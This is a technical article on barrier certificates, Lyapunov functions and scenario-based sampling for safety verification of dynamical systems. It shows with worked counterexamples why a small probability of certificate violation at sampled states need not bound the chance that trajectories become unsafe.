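# What a bounded probability of certificate violation implies for trajectory safety

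## Safety certificates and the scenario bound

A safety certificate is a function of a system's state that must satisfy certain inequalities. If they hold at every relevant state, they prove that the system never enters a dangerous region. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) introduced the barrier certificate as a way to prove safety. The older Lyapunov function is used to prove stability, the property that a system settles down to a resting point. Both let engineers reason about single states and what happens immediately after them, instead of infinitely many possible histories. For many modern systems nobody can check the inequalities at every state, so engineers check them at randomly drawn states and use a body of theory called the scenario approach to bound the share of states where they fail.

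### Barrier certificates

Suppose a system's state x is a list of n numbers, such as positions and speeds, that changes in discrete steps by a fixed rule, x(k+1) = f(x(k)). Let X be the set of all states under consideration, with f mapping X into itself. The trajectory from an initial state x(0) is the sequence x(0), x(1), x(2), … that the rule generates. The initial set X₀ contains the states where the system may start, and the unsafe set Xᵤ contains the states it must never enter. The system is safe if no trajectory from X₀ reaches Xᵤ.

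Simulation can expose a failure but cannot rule one out, since X₀ usually holds infinitely many starting points and a trajectory has no last step. A barrier certificate settles the matter without computing any trajectory. Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023), in *Co-Büchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, define it as a real-valued function B on X such that

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every x in X₀,
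- B(x) > 0 at every x in Xᵤ,
- B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) at every x in X.

The inequality between a state and its successor is the decrease condition, although B only has to avoid increasing.

Safety follows by induction on the step number. At step 0 the state lies in X₀, so B(x(0)) ≤ 0. If B(x(k)) ≤ 0 at some step k, the decrease condition at x(k) gives B(x(k+1)) ≤ B(x(k)) ≤ 0. So B stays at or below zero along the whole trajectory, and because B is positive everywhere in Xᵤ, the trajectory never enters Xᵤ.

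*A Physics-Informed Scenario Approach with Data Mitigation for Safety Verification* (Aminzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues, 2024) includes a price model that serves as a small example. The price follows x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1(5 − 2x(k)) on the interval from 0.5 to 2.7, so each step moves it a fifth of the way toward 2.5. It starts between 0.5 and 0.6, and prices of 2.6 and above are unsafe. The function B(x) = max(x − 2.5, 0) is a barrier certificate for this model because it is zero at all the initial prices, is at least 0.1 at the unsafe ones, and never increases from one step to the next, since each step multiplies the distance from 2.5 by 0.8.

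The induction uses the decrease condition once per step, at the trajectory's current state. Covering a thousand steps requires the inequality to hold at x(0), x(1), ..., x(999). Because we don't know in advance which states the trajectory will visit, the definition requires the inequality on all of X. If it fails at even one visited state, B may rise above zero at the next step, and the proof doesn't cover that step or any later one.

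In other words, {x : B(x) ≤ 0} is an invariant set, which no trajectory leaves once inside. Computer scientists call this reasoning the method of inductive invariants, which are properties that hold at the start and that every transition preserves. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) explains the connection. The induction needs only the weaker condition that B(f(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0, but the full decrease condition has a computational advantage. If two functions satisfy the barrier conditions, so does every weighted average of them. The certificates therefore form a convex set, which convex optimisation can search, and the scenario theorem below depends on this convexity.

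The constants vary between papers. Aminzadeh and colleagues require B ≤ α on the initial set, B ≥ ρ on the unsafe set with ρ > α, and B(f(x)) ≤ κB(x) for some κ between 0 and 1. The same induction works when α ≥ 0.

Murali and colleagues prove that every safe discrete-time system has a certificate. One such certificate, B, is 0 at the states that trajectories from X₀ can reach and 1 everywhere else. The successor of a reachable state is reachable, so B never increases from 0 to 1 along a trajectory. This construction doesn't help us find a certificate, because writing down B requires knowing the reachable set, and anyone who knows that set can already check whether the system is safe.

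### Continuous time and Lyapunov functions

In continuous time, the system follows a differential equation, ẋ = f(x), and the rate of change of B along the motion replaces the difference between successive values. The decrease condition becomes ∇B(x)·f(x) ≤ 0 at every x in X. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, proves safety by contradiction. Along a trajectory from X₀ to Xᵤ, B would rise from a value at or below zero to a positive one, so by the mean value theorem its rate of change would be positive at some moment, contradicting the decrease condition.

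Prajna also gives a version that imposes the derivative condition only on the surface where B(x) = 0. This version loses convexity and needs a strict inequality, ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0. Prajna and Jadbabaie had stated the theorem a year earlier with ≤ on that surface, but it fails for a simple system. Let ẋ = 1, start at x = −1, call x = 1 unsafe and take B(x) = x³. The rate of change of B is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, the only point where B vanishes. All the conditions of the earlier theorem hold, yet the trajectory reaches the unsafe state.

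A Lyapunov function proves convergence to an equilibrium x*, a state where the system stays put. It is a continuous function W with W(x*) = 0 and W(x) > 0 at every other state. Its decrease condition is W(f(x)) < W(x) at every x other than x*, or ∇W(x)·f(x) < 0 in continuous time. In discrete time, W falls at every step until the trajectory reaches x*, so the trajectory never leaves the set {x : W(x) ≤ c} in which it starts. If f is continuous and these sets are closed and bounded, W must converge to zero. If it levelled off at a positive value, the trajectory would return arbitrarily close to a state where one more step leaves W unchanged, which the decrease condition rules out. In the price model, W(x) = (x − 2.5)² is a Lyapunov function, and each step multiplies it by 0.64. As with barriers, the proof uses the inequality at every state the trajectory visits.

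### Why engineers check samples

For a known system with a polynomial f, a certificate can be verified exactly. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative. Prajna and Jadbabaie use this to turn the search for a polynomial barrier into a semidefinite program, a convex problem with good solvers. For fixed polynomial degrees, the amount of computation grows only polynomially in the number of state variables. Prajna cites a successful application to a NASA life support system with ten continuous variables and six operating modes.

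A learned controller usually breaks the polynomial assumption because f contains a neural network. Engineers often make the certificate a neural network too. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the general pipeline as training the certificate to satisfy the barrier conditions on sampled states, then running a formal verifier over the whole state space. Both *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) point out that without the verifier, the result is only a candidate certificate with no guarantee.

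Verification also takes the most computation. A common method divides the state space into cells and bounds the inequalities on each one, and the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) measured this growth on a family of noisy systems of increasing dimension. Their cell-based method, which trains and verifies together, needed 607 cells and 14 seconds in two dimensions, 61,228 cells and over an hour in four, and 342,208 cells and nearly 32 hours in five, which they treat as the practical limit. Their alternative, which enforces the conditions at 100,000 random states, took under 3 seconds in five dimensions and under 10 seconds in ten.

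In other cases nobody has a formula for f, so a verifier can't be used. Engineers can then evaluate B(f(x)) only at states from which they have observed the system take a step. In *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) collect such data as pairs, each made up of a starting state xᵢ and the next state they record. The scenario approach requires independent samples, so, as Aminzadeh and colleagues note, each run of the system supplies only one usable pair.

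### The scenario program and its theorem

The candidate certificate can be written as a weighted sum of chosen functions, B(q, x) = q₁l₁(x) + … + qₘlₘ(x), where the l's might be the monomials up to some degree. Choosing a certificate then means choosing the coefficients q. At any one state x, each barrier condition is a linear inequality in q. Requiring the conditions to hold at every x gives an optimisation problem with finitely many unknowns and infinitely many constraints. Such problems are NP-hard in many cases (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009, *The scenario approach for systems and control design*).

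The scenario program keeps the unknowns and drops all but N of the constraints. The engineer picks a probability distribution P on X, called the sampling distribution, draws N states from it independently, and optimises subject to the conditions at those N states. Aminzadeh et al. and Salamati et al. both minimise a slack variable, the amount by which the inequalities may fail. If the minimum is zero or less, the barrier conditions hold at every sampled state. The d decision variables include the slack, the coefficients and any adjustable thresholds.

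The resulting function may still fail the conditions at states outside the sample. Call the set of those states the violation set V and its measure P(V) the violation probability. In 2008 Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that for a convex program with d decision variables

Prob{ P(V) > ε } ≤ Σ (i = 0 to d−1) C(N, i) · ε^i · (1−ε)^(N−i).

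The probability on the left is over the random draw of the N samples, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is a binomial tail, the chance of at most d − 1 heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. If N is large enough that this tail is no more than a small number β, the bound P(V) ≤ ε holds with confidence 1−β.

A certificate chosen before any sampling shows where such a bound comes from. If its violation probability exceeds ε, each sample falls outside V with probability below 1−ε, and all N samples do so with probability below (1−ε)^N. Finding no violations in many samples is therefore strong evidence that V has low probability. This argument fails when an optimiser chooses the certificate, because the certificate is then fitted to the same samples used to test it.

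Campi and Garatti repair the argument by counting the samples that shape the solution. A sampled constraint is a support constraint if removing it would change the optimum, and a convex program in d variables has at most d of these, however large N is. Suppose it has exactly d. Those d samples determine the solution, and the remaining N − d serve as an honest test of it: if the solution has violation probability α, they all avoid its violation set with probability (1−α)^(N−d). Campi and Garatti show that the violation probability of a solution built from d samples alone is at most α with probability α^d, whatever the problem. Adding up over the C(N, d) possible groups of supporting samples gives

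C(N, d) · ∫ (from ε to 1) (1−α)^(N−d) · d · α^(d−1) dα,

and this integral equals the binomial tail. So for problems with exactly d support constraints the theorem is an equality, and no sharper bound can hold for all convex programs. For the rest it is an upper bound, and *On the computational complexity and generalization properties* (2014) notes that any known cap on the number of support constraints may stand in for d.

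One illustration of the scenario bound, from outside control, takes 1,650 points drawn from an unknown distribution in the plane and fits the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all. The strip has three parameters. With confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵, it contains at least 99% of the distribution's total mass, counting the mass in regions where no point fell. For the same problem, an earlier bound by Calafiore and Campi put the probability of failure at no more than 48.4, which is uninformative because a probability never exceeds 1.

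The theorem requires independent samples and convexity in the decision variables. It also requires every finite version of the program to have a feasible region with a nonempty interior and a unique solution, though a tie-breaking rule removes the need for uniqueness. It assumes nothing about the shape of P and does not depend on the number of state variables. Convexity is the hardest condition for neural certificates to meet. Kong and colleagues meet it by training the network first and then optimising only the last layer's weights and one threshold, which makes the scenario program linear. The theorem would not apply if they optimised the other layers in the same program.

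For planning an experiment, Campi and colleagues give a simpler condition that is enough to guarantee the result:

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d).

Suppose the certificate is a cubic polynomial in two state variables and its ten coefficients are the only decision variables, so d = 10. With β = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 0.001, ln(10⁹) is about 20.72, adding 10 gives 30.72, and multiplying by 2,000 gives about 61,450 samples. The formula somewhat overestimates the number needed, since solving the binomial condition numerically for the same values gives about 41,700. For a certificate chosen in advance, with nothing left to optimise, (1−ε)^N ≤ β already holds at N = 20,713. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020) runs the calculation the other way, fixing the number of samples and the chance of failure and solving for ε.

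The method's main appeal is that the state dimension does not appear in the formula, but d tends to grow with that dimension. A full cubic polynomial in ten state variables has 286 coefficients, so the same ε and β require about 613,000 samples.

### The two probabilities

The theorem contains two probabilities, which concern different random draws. Once the engineer has drawn the data and solved the program, V is a fixed set, and ε bounds P(V), the probability that one new state drawn from P lands in V. The other probability, β, bounds the chance of drawing a data set for which P(V) exceeds ε. An unlucky draw can leave large parts of X unrepresented, and Campi and colleagues mention the extreme case of drawing the same constraint N times. P(V) may then be far larger than ε, and the computed solution may not reveal this.

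Salamati and colleagues interpret the confidence in frequentist terms, as the long-run success rate of a procedure over repeated data sets. If a billion laboratories each drew their own 61,450 states and computed their own certificate in the example above, on average at most one would get a certificate with a violation probability above 0.001. The other certificates would each fail on at most one state in a thousand, as measured by P, and the high confidence does not make that fraction smaller.

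Lowering ε takes many more samples than lowering β. The sample count depends on β only through a logarithm, so lowering β from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸ raises the count in the example from 61,450 to about 102,900. Lowering ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ instead raises it to about 61 million. Authors therefore usually set β low enough to ignore, which leaves ε as the parameter that matters in practice.

The meaning of ε depends on P, which the engineer chooses. Campi and colleagues allow P to describe either how likely each situation is or how much weight the designer gives it. If P is uniform over X, ε is an upper bound on the fraction of the state space's volume that V occupies. For the ten-dimensional system, Kong and colleagues reached ε = 0.0013 with 100,000 samples and 0.00013 with a million, both at confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. These state-level guarantees bound the share of states where a certificate condition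 fails, but they don't establish whether any trajectory passes through those states.

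## What the bound says, and which sampled condition it concerns

The scenario theorem bounds the probability that one state, drawn from P, lands in the violation set V. A safety claim is about a trajectory, which starts at a random initial state and then goes wherever the dynamics take it. To compare the two, fix a horizon of T steps, draw x(0) from some distribution on X₀, and let V be the set of states where the decrease condition fails. Suppose for now that the initial-set and unsafe-set conditions hold exactly. Three probabilities then matter:

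- The violation probability, P(V), is the share of states that violate the condition, as measured by P.
- The visit probability is the chance that at least one of the states x(0), …, x(T−1) lies in V.
- The failure probability is the chance that at least one of the states x(0), …, x(T) lies in the unsafe set Xᵤ.

The failure probability is at most the visit probability, because every trajectory that becomes unsafe within T steps visits V first. If a trajectory avoids V at steps 0 to T−1, the decrease condition holds at every step where the usual induction needs it. B therefore stays at or below zero through step T, and none of the states x(0), …, x(T) is unsafe.

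The converse fails because a trajectory can visit V without reaching the unsafe set Xᵤ. For example, B may rise from −5 to −4 and stay well below zero. B may also become positive at a safe state, since the conditions require it to be positive on Xᵤ but allow it to be positive elsewhere. A trajectory can reach Xᵤ only by passing through a state where B(x) ≤ 0 and B(f(x)) > 0, and V may contain no such state.

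In the price model, suppose an engineer tries B(x) = x − 2.55. This function is negative at the initial prices and positive at the unsafe ones, which begin at 2.6, but it increases over time wherever the price is below 2.5. With P uniform on the interval from 0.5 to 2.7, the violation probability is 2/2.2, or about 0.91. Every trajectory climbs toward 2.5 but never reaches it, so the visit probability is 1 and the failure probability is 0.

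If we replace the uniform distribution with one that puts only 1% of its weight below 2.5, the violation probability drops to 0.01, but the visit probability is still 1. Visits and failures depend on the initial distribution and on f, not on P. So P(V) can't bound the visit probability. It can't bound the failure probability either, because a set of tiny measure can lie across the path of every trajectory.

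### Sampling the initial-set condition

A barrier certificate has three conditions, and the meaning of ε depends on which of them the engineer checked by sampling. In the best case, the engineer proves the decrease and unsafe-set conditions everywhere and samples only the initial-set condition. P is then a distribution on X₀, and V is the set of initial states with B(x) > 0. A trajectory from any other initial state starts with B ≤ 0 and, by induction, stays safe forever. All initial states that lead to unsafe trajectories therefore lie in V, so their probability under P is at most ε.

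If the system's real initial state also follows P, the failure probability is at most ε, however long the system runs. This trajectory-level guarantee follows from the state-level one because each trajectory uses the sampled condition exactly once, at its initial state, which is drawn from P.

Xue, Fränzle and colleagues (2019) use this design in *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*. In a hybrid system, the state flows continuously within one of several modes and sometimes jumps to another mode. Their "PAC barrier certificate" (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory) must satisfy the unsafe-set condition and the conditions on flows and jumps everywhere, under all disturbances. Only the initial-set condition may fail, on at most a fraction ε of the initial states. They prove that, with confidence at least 1−β, trajectories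 from at least a fraction 1−ε of the initial states never enter the unsafe region.

The method enforces the other conditions everywhere by cutting the relevant sets into boxes and using interval arithmetic to bound each term of a polynomial B on each box. This replaces infinitely many inequalities with finitely many linear ones, which are somewhat stricter than necessary. A linear program then pushes B toward zero or below at N sampled initial states. Samples where B remains positive count as violations and raise ε.

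A state can fail the initial-set condition and still be safe, and their model of two connected tanks shows how far the bound on violations can exceed the actual probability of an unsafe trajectory. They computed three certificates from 10,000 samples each, treating part of the unsafe set as a single box, then as 25 boxes, then as 100. They had to discard 3,559 violating samples in the first run, 9 in the second and none in the third. Their parameter table lists ε as 0.47, 0.02 and 0.008 for the three runs, each with β = 10⁻¹². A solver then confirmed that the third certificate satisfies all the conditions everywhere, so the system was safe in every run and the 0.47 was due to a poor certificate.

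For the same three runs, the paper's text gives smaller values of ε (0.359, 0.004 and 0.003) than its table. These are too low because the calculation treats a single threshold as the only decision variable, although the same samples also determined the polynomial's coefficients. The first two values also omit the square-root term in the paper's formula, and including it would raise them to about 0.403 and 0.007. The table's values remain valid even when one counts all 25 decision variables.

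The design also scales well. For a system with 101 state variables, the program that imposed every condition everywhere had no solution, at least with undivided boxes. Sampling the initial-set condition gave a certificate with ε = 0.05, according to the same table. Xue and colleagues planned to sample the remaining conditions too, but the argument above would no longer apply.

### Sampling the unsafe-set condition

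If the engineer samples the unsafe-set condition, V consists of the unsafe states where B(x) ≤ 0. The other two conditions keep each trajectory inside the set {x : B(x) ≤ 0}, but that set includes V. The scenario bound limits the size of V without ruling out that trajectories enter it.

The price model has the valid certificate B(x) = max(x − 2.5, 0). If prices from 2.49999 to 2.5 also count as unsafe, that interval becomes the violation set, because B is zero there. Its measure under the uniform distribution is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. A sample of 61,450 prices, the number that gave ε = 0.001 for a cubic certificate in two variables, misses it with probability about 0.76. Yet every trajectory approaches 2.5 from below and enters the interval by step 55.

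Engineers can often avoid this problem, because they know the unsafe set and the condition doesn't involve f. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, build the condition into the formula for the certificate. They use the opposite sign convention, so the certificate must be nonnegative on the safe set and negative outside it. They set it to a negative constant outside the safe set and to a polynomial inside, written in a form that is nonnegative whenever its coefficients are. Both sign conditions then hold for every permitted choice of coefficients. They do this partly because such conditions "cannot be reliably checked by sampling".

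The formula also allows the constant to be assigned when a prediction puts the next state outside the safe set, without sending the real system there.

### Sampling the decrease condition

That leaves the decrease condition, which is the only one of the three that involves the dynamics and so the hardest to verify everywhere. It must hold at every step of a trajectory, at states determined by the dynamics, and a single failure can be enough for the trajectory to escape. Without further assumptions, P(V) ≤ ε therefore gives no bound on the failure probability, even for a horizon of one step. The whole initial set may have measure below ε and lie inside V, in which case every trajectory could become unsafe on the first step.

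What does follow is a statement about one step from a state drawn from P. Wu and colleagues prove such a statement for systems with random disturbances and unknown dynamics. Each of their samples pairs a random state in the safe set with the state that follows it. Their program has m coefficients and a slack variable, and they require

N ≥ (2 / (α₁α₂)) · (ln(1/β) + m + 1).

If the program then satisfies the decrease condition at all the samples with no slack, then with confidence 1−β, from at least a fraction 1−α₁ of the states in the safe set, the system stays safe at the next step with probability at least 1−α₂.

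The product α₁α₂ appears because the scenario theorem bounds the joint probability, over a random state and a random disturbance, that the decrease condition fails. If this probability is at most α₁α₂, then at most a share α₁ of the states can each have a chance above α₂ of failing the condition. Otherwise, those states alone would make the joint probability exceed α₁α₂.

They propose applying the guarantee afresh at each step of a running system, and they acknowledge that it doesn't cover every trajectory. Moreover, 1−α₁ is a fraction of the safe set's volume. It equals the probability that the current state is good only if that state is uniformly distributed, and the state usually isn't uniformly distributed after a few steps of the dynamics.

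In *CPED-NCBFs*, MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025) train a neural control barrier function, which is a barrier certificate for a system with a control input, on expert demonstrations. They then test held-out samples from three regions, one for each condition. They use conformal prediction, which turns the ranking of held-out scores into a bound on future ones. Their theorem bounds the share of violating states in each region separately. It doesn't establish their stated objective, which is to "guarantee safety across the state space with high probability". In the region where the derivative condition applies, it bounds only P(V), with the limits described above.

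In *Verification of Quantum Circuits through Barrier Certificates using a Scenario Approach*, Hu, Lopata and colleagues (2025) also sample all three conditions, but only to find a candidate certificate. A solver then searches the whole state space for a counterexample. For a circuit that applies Z gates to three qubits, 20,000 samples per region produced a candidate that the solver confirmed, so the proof of safety doesn't involve ε. For a single-qubit Hadamard gate over an unlimited horizon, the solver reached its 300-second limit, and they recorded the outcome as unknown.

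Another option is to sample trajectories. The method in *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems* (2022) draws random initial conditions and parameters, runs the system for a fixed number of steps and records the transitions. The resulting violation probability applies to trajectories from new random starts.

### Noise and the violation bound

In a noisy system, even a flawless certificate usually leaves some chance of failure, so a second probability appears beside ε. The scenario method of Kong and colleagues reports both. Their systems follow a stochastic differential equation, dx = f(x) dt + g(x) dw, where w is Brownian motion, a continuous random jitter. The state must reach a goal set before it touches the unsafe set. Their certificate is a smooth function B with a level r > 0 such that

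- B(x) ≥ 0 at every x in X,
- B(x) ≤ 1 at every x in X₀,
- B(x) ≥ r at every x in Xᵤ,
- 𝒢[B](x) < 0 at every x outside the interiors of the goal and unsafe sets.

Here 𝒢[B](x), the generator of B, is the expected rate of change of B at x. It equals ∇B(x)·f(x) plus a noise term, ½ Σᵢⱼ (g(x)g(x)ᵀ)ᵢⱼ ∂²B/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. The fourth condition is therefore the decrease condition, imposed on average over the noise.

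If all four conditions hold everywhere, the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/r from every initial state. B starts at 1 or less, and its expected value never increases before the state reaches the goal or the unsafe set. B is at least r in the unsafe set and is never negative elsewhere, so if the state reaches the unsafe set first with probability p, the expected value of B at the end is at least p·r. Hence p·r ≤ 1, and p ≤ 1/r. The state must eventually reach one of the two sets, because otherwise the expected value of B would become negative. For example, r = 20 gives a success probability of at least 0.95.

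This probability comes entirely from the noise, not from sampling, so it would be the same if somebody had verified the four conditions by hand.

The paper uses sampling in Theorem 4. At each state, Kong and colleagues define h(x) as the total amount by which B breaks the conditions that apply there. A state is a violation if h(x) > 0, so a single ε covers all four conditions. They draw as many states from P as the sample-size formula of Campi and colleagues requires, with d equal to the number of weights and biases in the network's last layer. They then choose these weights and biases, along with r, to make r as large as possible while keeping h(x) ≤ 0 at every sample. Strictly, d should be one larger, since r is also a decision variable. According to the theorem, P(V) ≤ ε with confidence at least 1−β. The optimisation is necessary in practice because, when they kept the pre-trained weights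 fixed, at least one sample violated a condition in every case they tried.

The theorem doesn't include the probability of reaching the goal. Kong and colleagues add that the bound 1 − 1/r follows if the conditions also hold inside the small violating set. They write of that set, "No guarantee is provided within this region". But a violating set in which all the conditions hold is empty, so to get the bound they must assume what a full verification would have proved.

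Suppose the method returns r = 1,000 and ε = 0.001. The value 1 − 1/r = 0.999 is a probability over the noise and is valid only if V is empty, while ε bounds the chance that a state drawn from P lies in V. The two therefore can't be combined to conclude that the system succeeds with a probability of about 0.998. If V isn't empty, the actual success probability could be much lower.

The same expected-value argument shows how much a nonempty V can raise the bound on failure. Suppose only the fourth condition fails, and 𝒢[B] may be positive in V but never exceeds γ. Let τ be the average time the state spends in V before it reaches the goal or the unsafe set. The expected value of B can then grow from 1 to at most 1 + γτ, and the chance of reaching the unsafe set first is at most (1 + γτ)/r. With r = 20, γ = 10 and τ = 0.5, the bound on failure rises from 5% to 30%. The scenario theorem does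 not limit γ or τ.

Covering four conditions with one ε creates another difficulty, since the violations may all fall in the same region. In the ten-dimensional test system, the initial set is a box whose sides are a twentieth as long as those of X, so it occupies about 10⁻¹³ of the volume and even a million uniform samples would almost certainly miss it. Kong and colleagues therefore draw a tenth of their samples from each of the initial, goal and unsafe sets, and the rest from elsewhere. Even then, an ε of 0.001 allows violations on up to 1% of the initial set, because that set has a probability of only 0.1 under this sampling.

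For ε to describe the noise, the samples must be disturbances instead of states. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) assumes that f is known, draws random disturbances, and imposes the certificate's conditions at every relevant state for each one. Its ε bounds the chance of a harmful disturbance at whatever state the trajectory has reached. Because the disturbances at different steps are independent, the chance of avoiding harmful ones for K steps is at least (1−ε)^K.

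## How a small violation set can let every trajectory escape

A bound on P(V) limits the size of the violation set but not its location. The location matters because dynamics tend to carry many initial states through the same few places. Controllers are often designed to do this, since they are meant to bring a system to a target. If the violation set covers one of those places, nearly every trajectory passes through it, however small the set is. The two examples below, a map on an interval and a flow in a disc, have no noise or sampling error. In both, the state-level guarantee is true, yet nearly every trajectory becomes unsafe.

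### A map that sends every state through the violation set

Let the state be a number between 0 and 2, with unsafe set [1.5, 2]. Both the initial distribution and the sampling distribution P are uniform on [0, 1). The candidate certificate B(x) = max(0, x − 1) is zero at every initial state and at least 0.5 at every unsafe state, so only the decrease condition remains to be checked.

Choose a small ε, and let I be the interval of length ε centred on 1/2. The rule f is as follows:

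- Outside I, including the states from 1 to 2, f(x) = 1/2.
- On the middle half of I, from 1/2 − ε/4 to 1/2 + ε/4, f(x) = 1.75.
- On the remaining quarter at each end of I, f follows a straight line between 1/2 and 1.75.

The rule is continuous. Each straight join covers a height of 1.25 over a distance of ε/4, so its slope is 5/ε in size.

Outside I, the next state is 1/2, where B is zero, so the decrease condition holds. Inside I, B(x) is zero, and the condition fails exactly where f(x) > 1. Each join rises above 1 after two-fifths of its length, a distance of ε/10. The violation set V is therefore an interval of length ε − 2(ε/10) = 0.8ε, so P(V) = 0.8ε and the bound P(V) ≤ ε holds.

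Any initial state outside I moves to 1/2, in the middle of V, on the first step and to 1.75, which is unsafe, on the second. The failure probability over two steps is therefore at least 1 − ε. Inside I, states in the middle half become unsafe after one step, and most states in the joins become unsafe within three. Only two initial states stay safe forever, namely the fixed point in the right-hand join, where f(x) = x, and the single point in the left-hand join that f maps to it. The failure probability over an unlimited horizon is therefore 1.

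The argument works for every small ε, so making ε smaller doesn't help. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the violation probability is 8 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose an engineer draws 20,713 samples, enough to establish a bound of 0.001 for a certificate chosen in advance. With probability about 0.98, none of the samples lands in V, and the engineer correctly concludes that P(V) ≤ 0.001. Yet at least 999,999 in a million initial states lead to an unsafe state after two steps.

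P assigns zero probability to the point 1/2, but nearly every trajectory is there after one step. The next section uses density ratios to measure this kind of mismatch.

The scenario theorem makes no assumption about the slope of f, so it allows a map as steep as this one. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the slope is five million, so two states a quarter of a millionth apart can have successors 1.25 apart. Few physical processes behave like this, and a known limit on the slope would exclude the example once ε is small enough, which is the idea behind the smoothness assumptions discussed later. However, controllers that switch between actions can make the combined system discontinuous.

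### A leak in the unit disc

The second example runs in continuous time and has no extreme speeds. It follows the sign convention common in work on control barrier functions, where the certificate h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The safe set is the unit disc, P is uniform on it, and h = 1 − r², where r is the distance from the centre. The decrease condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

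for some fixed α > 0. Under this condition h may fall, but only slowly when it is close to zero. If the condition holds throughout the disc, h shrinks no faster than e^(−αt) and never becomes negative, so no trajectory leaves.

Let the state rotate about the centre at one radian per unit of time while drifting outward at speed

dr/dt = (α/4) · r(1 − r²).

Then dh/dt = −2r · dr/dt = −(α/2)r²h. Since r² is at most 1, h falls at no more than half the permitted rate. Every trajectory except the one at the centre spirals toward the edge of the disc without reaching it.

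We now change the flow in one patch, where the angle is between 0 and 0.1 radians and r is above 0.95, so that the state still rotates but also moves outward at speed 1. The patch has area 0.05 × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.004875, about 0.16% of the disc's area. Inside it, dh/dt = −2r is at most −1.9, while −αh is at least −0.0975α. The condition therefore fails throughout the patch for any α below about 19. For a larger α, it fails only in the outer part, so V is even smaller.

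Every trajectory except the one at the centre now leaves the disc. The ratio r²/(1 − r²) grows by a factor of e^(αt/2), so r passes 0.95 after a finite time. The rotation then brings the state to the patch within one full turn, or about 6.3 units of time. Crossing the patch takes 0.1 units of time, and at speed 1 the state reaches the edge in less than 0.05. A trajectory that enters partway through the patch's range of angles may rotate out of the patch before it reaches the edge, but it leaves the disc on the next pass.

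With α = 1, a trajectory that starts at r = 0.5 leaves before time 13. By time 30, every trajectory that started at least 0.01 from the centre has left, and those starting points make up 99.99% of the disc.

A much smaller patch has the same effect. If we shrink both its dimensions tenfold, to angles between 0 and 0.01 and r above 0.995, it covers about 0.0016% of the disc. Trajectories take about 4.7/α more units of time to drift out that far, and then they escape as before. The probability that all 20,713 of the engineer's samples would miss this patch is about 0.72. The velocity jumps at the edge of the patch, but smoothing the jump over a thin rim would only delay some of the exits.

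### Why the boundary decides

A theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942 explains why such a thin patch is enough. For a system ẋ = f(x) with a unique solution from each initial state, a closed set A is invariant if and only if, at every point x of its boundary, the velocity f(x) lies in the tangent cone of A at x. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) defines this cone as the set of directions z for which the distance from x + τz to A, divided by τ, comes arbitrarily close to zero as τ shrinks. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) describes the condition geometrically, as the velocity pointing into the set or along its edge. At an interior point, a short enough step in any direction stays inside A, so the cone contains every direction and the theorem does not restrict the velocity.

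When A is the set where h(x) ≥ 0 for a smooth h, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) states this version and requires the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary. The cubic barrier in the first section violates that requirement at x = 0, where a trajectory crosses the boundary.

For one half of the proof, if dh/dt is negative at a boundary point, a trajectory starting there leaves the set at once. For the other half, Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints*, add to the velocity a small push δφ(x) that points strictly inward everywhere on the boundary. In the modified system, h is increasing at every boundary point, so no trajectory can cross. As δ goes to zero, the modified trajectories approach the original ones, so these also stay inside because the set is closed.

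The disc's boundary is the circle r = 1. Outside the patch, dh/dt is zero on this circle, so the flow runs along it. On the arc inside the patch, dh/dt is −2, so Nagumo's condition fails. The arc makes up 1.6% of the circle, but the whole circle has zero area, so uniform sampling never tests the states that determine whether the disc is invariant.

Samples from the interior do provide indirect evidence. The inequality dh/dt ≥ −αh reduces to Nagumo's condition on the boundary and extends it inward, where it lets h decrease at a rate of up to αh. Engineers adopted this extension mainly for control. According to *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions* (2024), conditions that apply only on the boundary are difficult to implement. Konda and colleagues add that a controller built on such conditions has constraints that are active only on a set of measure zero, which can make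 it discontinuous and sensitive to noise. If f and the gradient of h are continuous, an inequality that fails at a boundary point also fails at nearby interior states, so V has positive area, though that area can be arbitrarily small.

Moving the patch inward can prevent trajectories from escaping, even if its area stays the same. Suppose α = 1 and the outward speed of 1 applies where the angle is between 0 and 0.1 and r is between 0.5 and about 0.59, which gives a patch with the original area. The condition fails throughout this patch, since dh/dt is at most −1 while −h is at least −0.75. But no trajectory leaves the disc, because the patch does not change the flow on the boundary.

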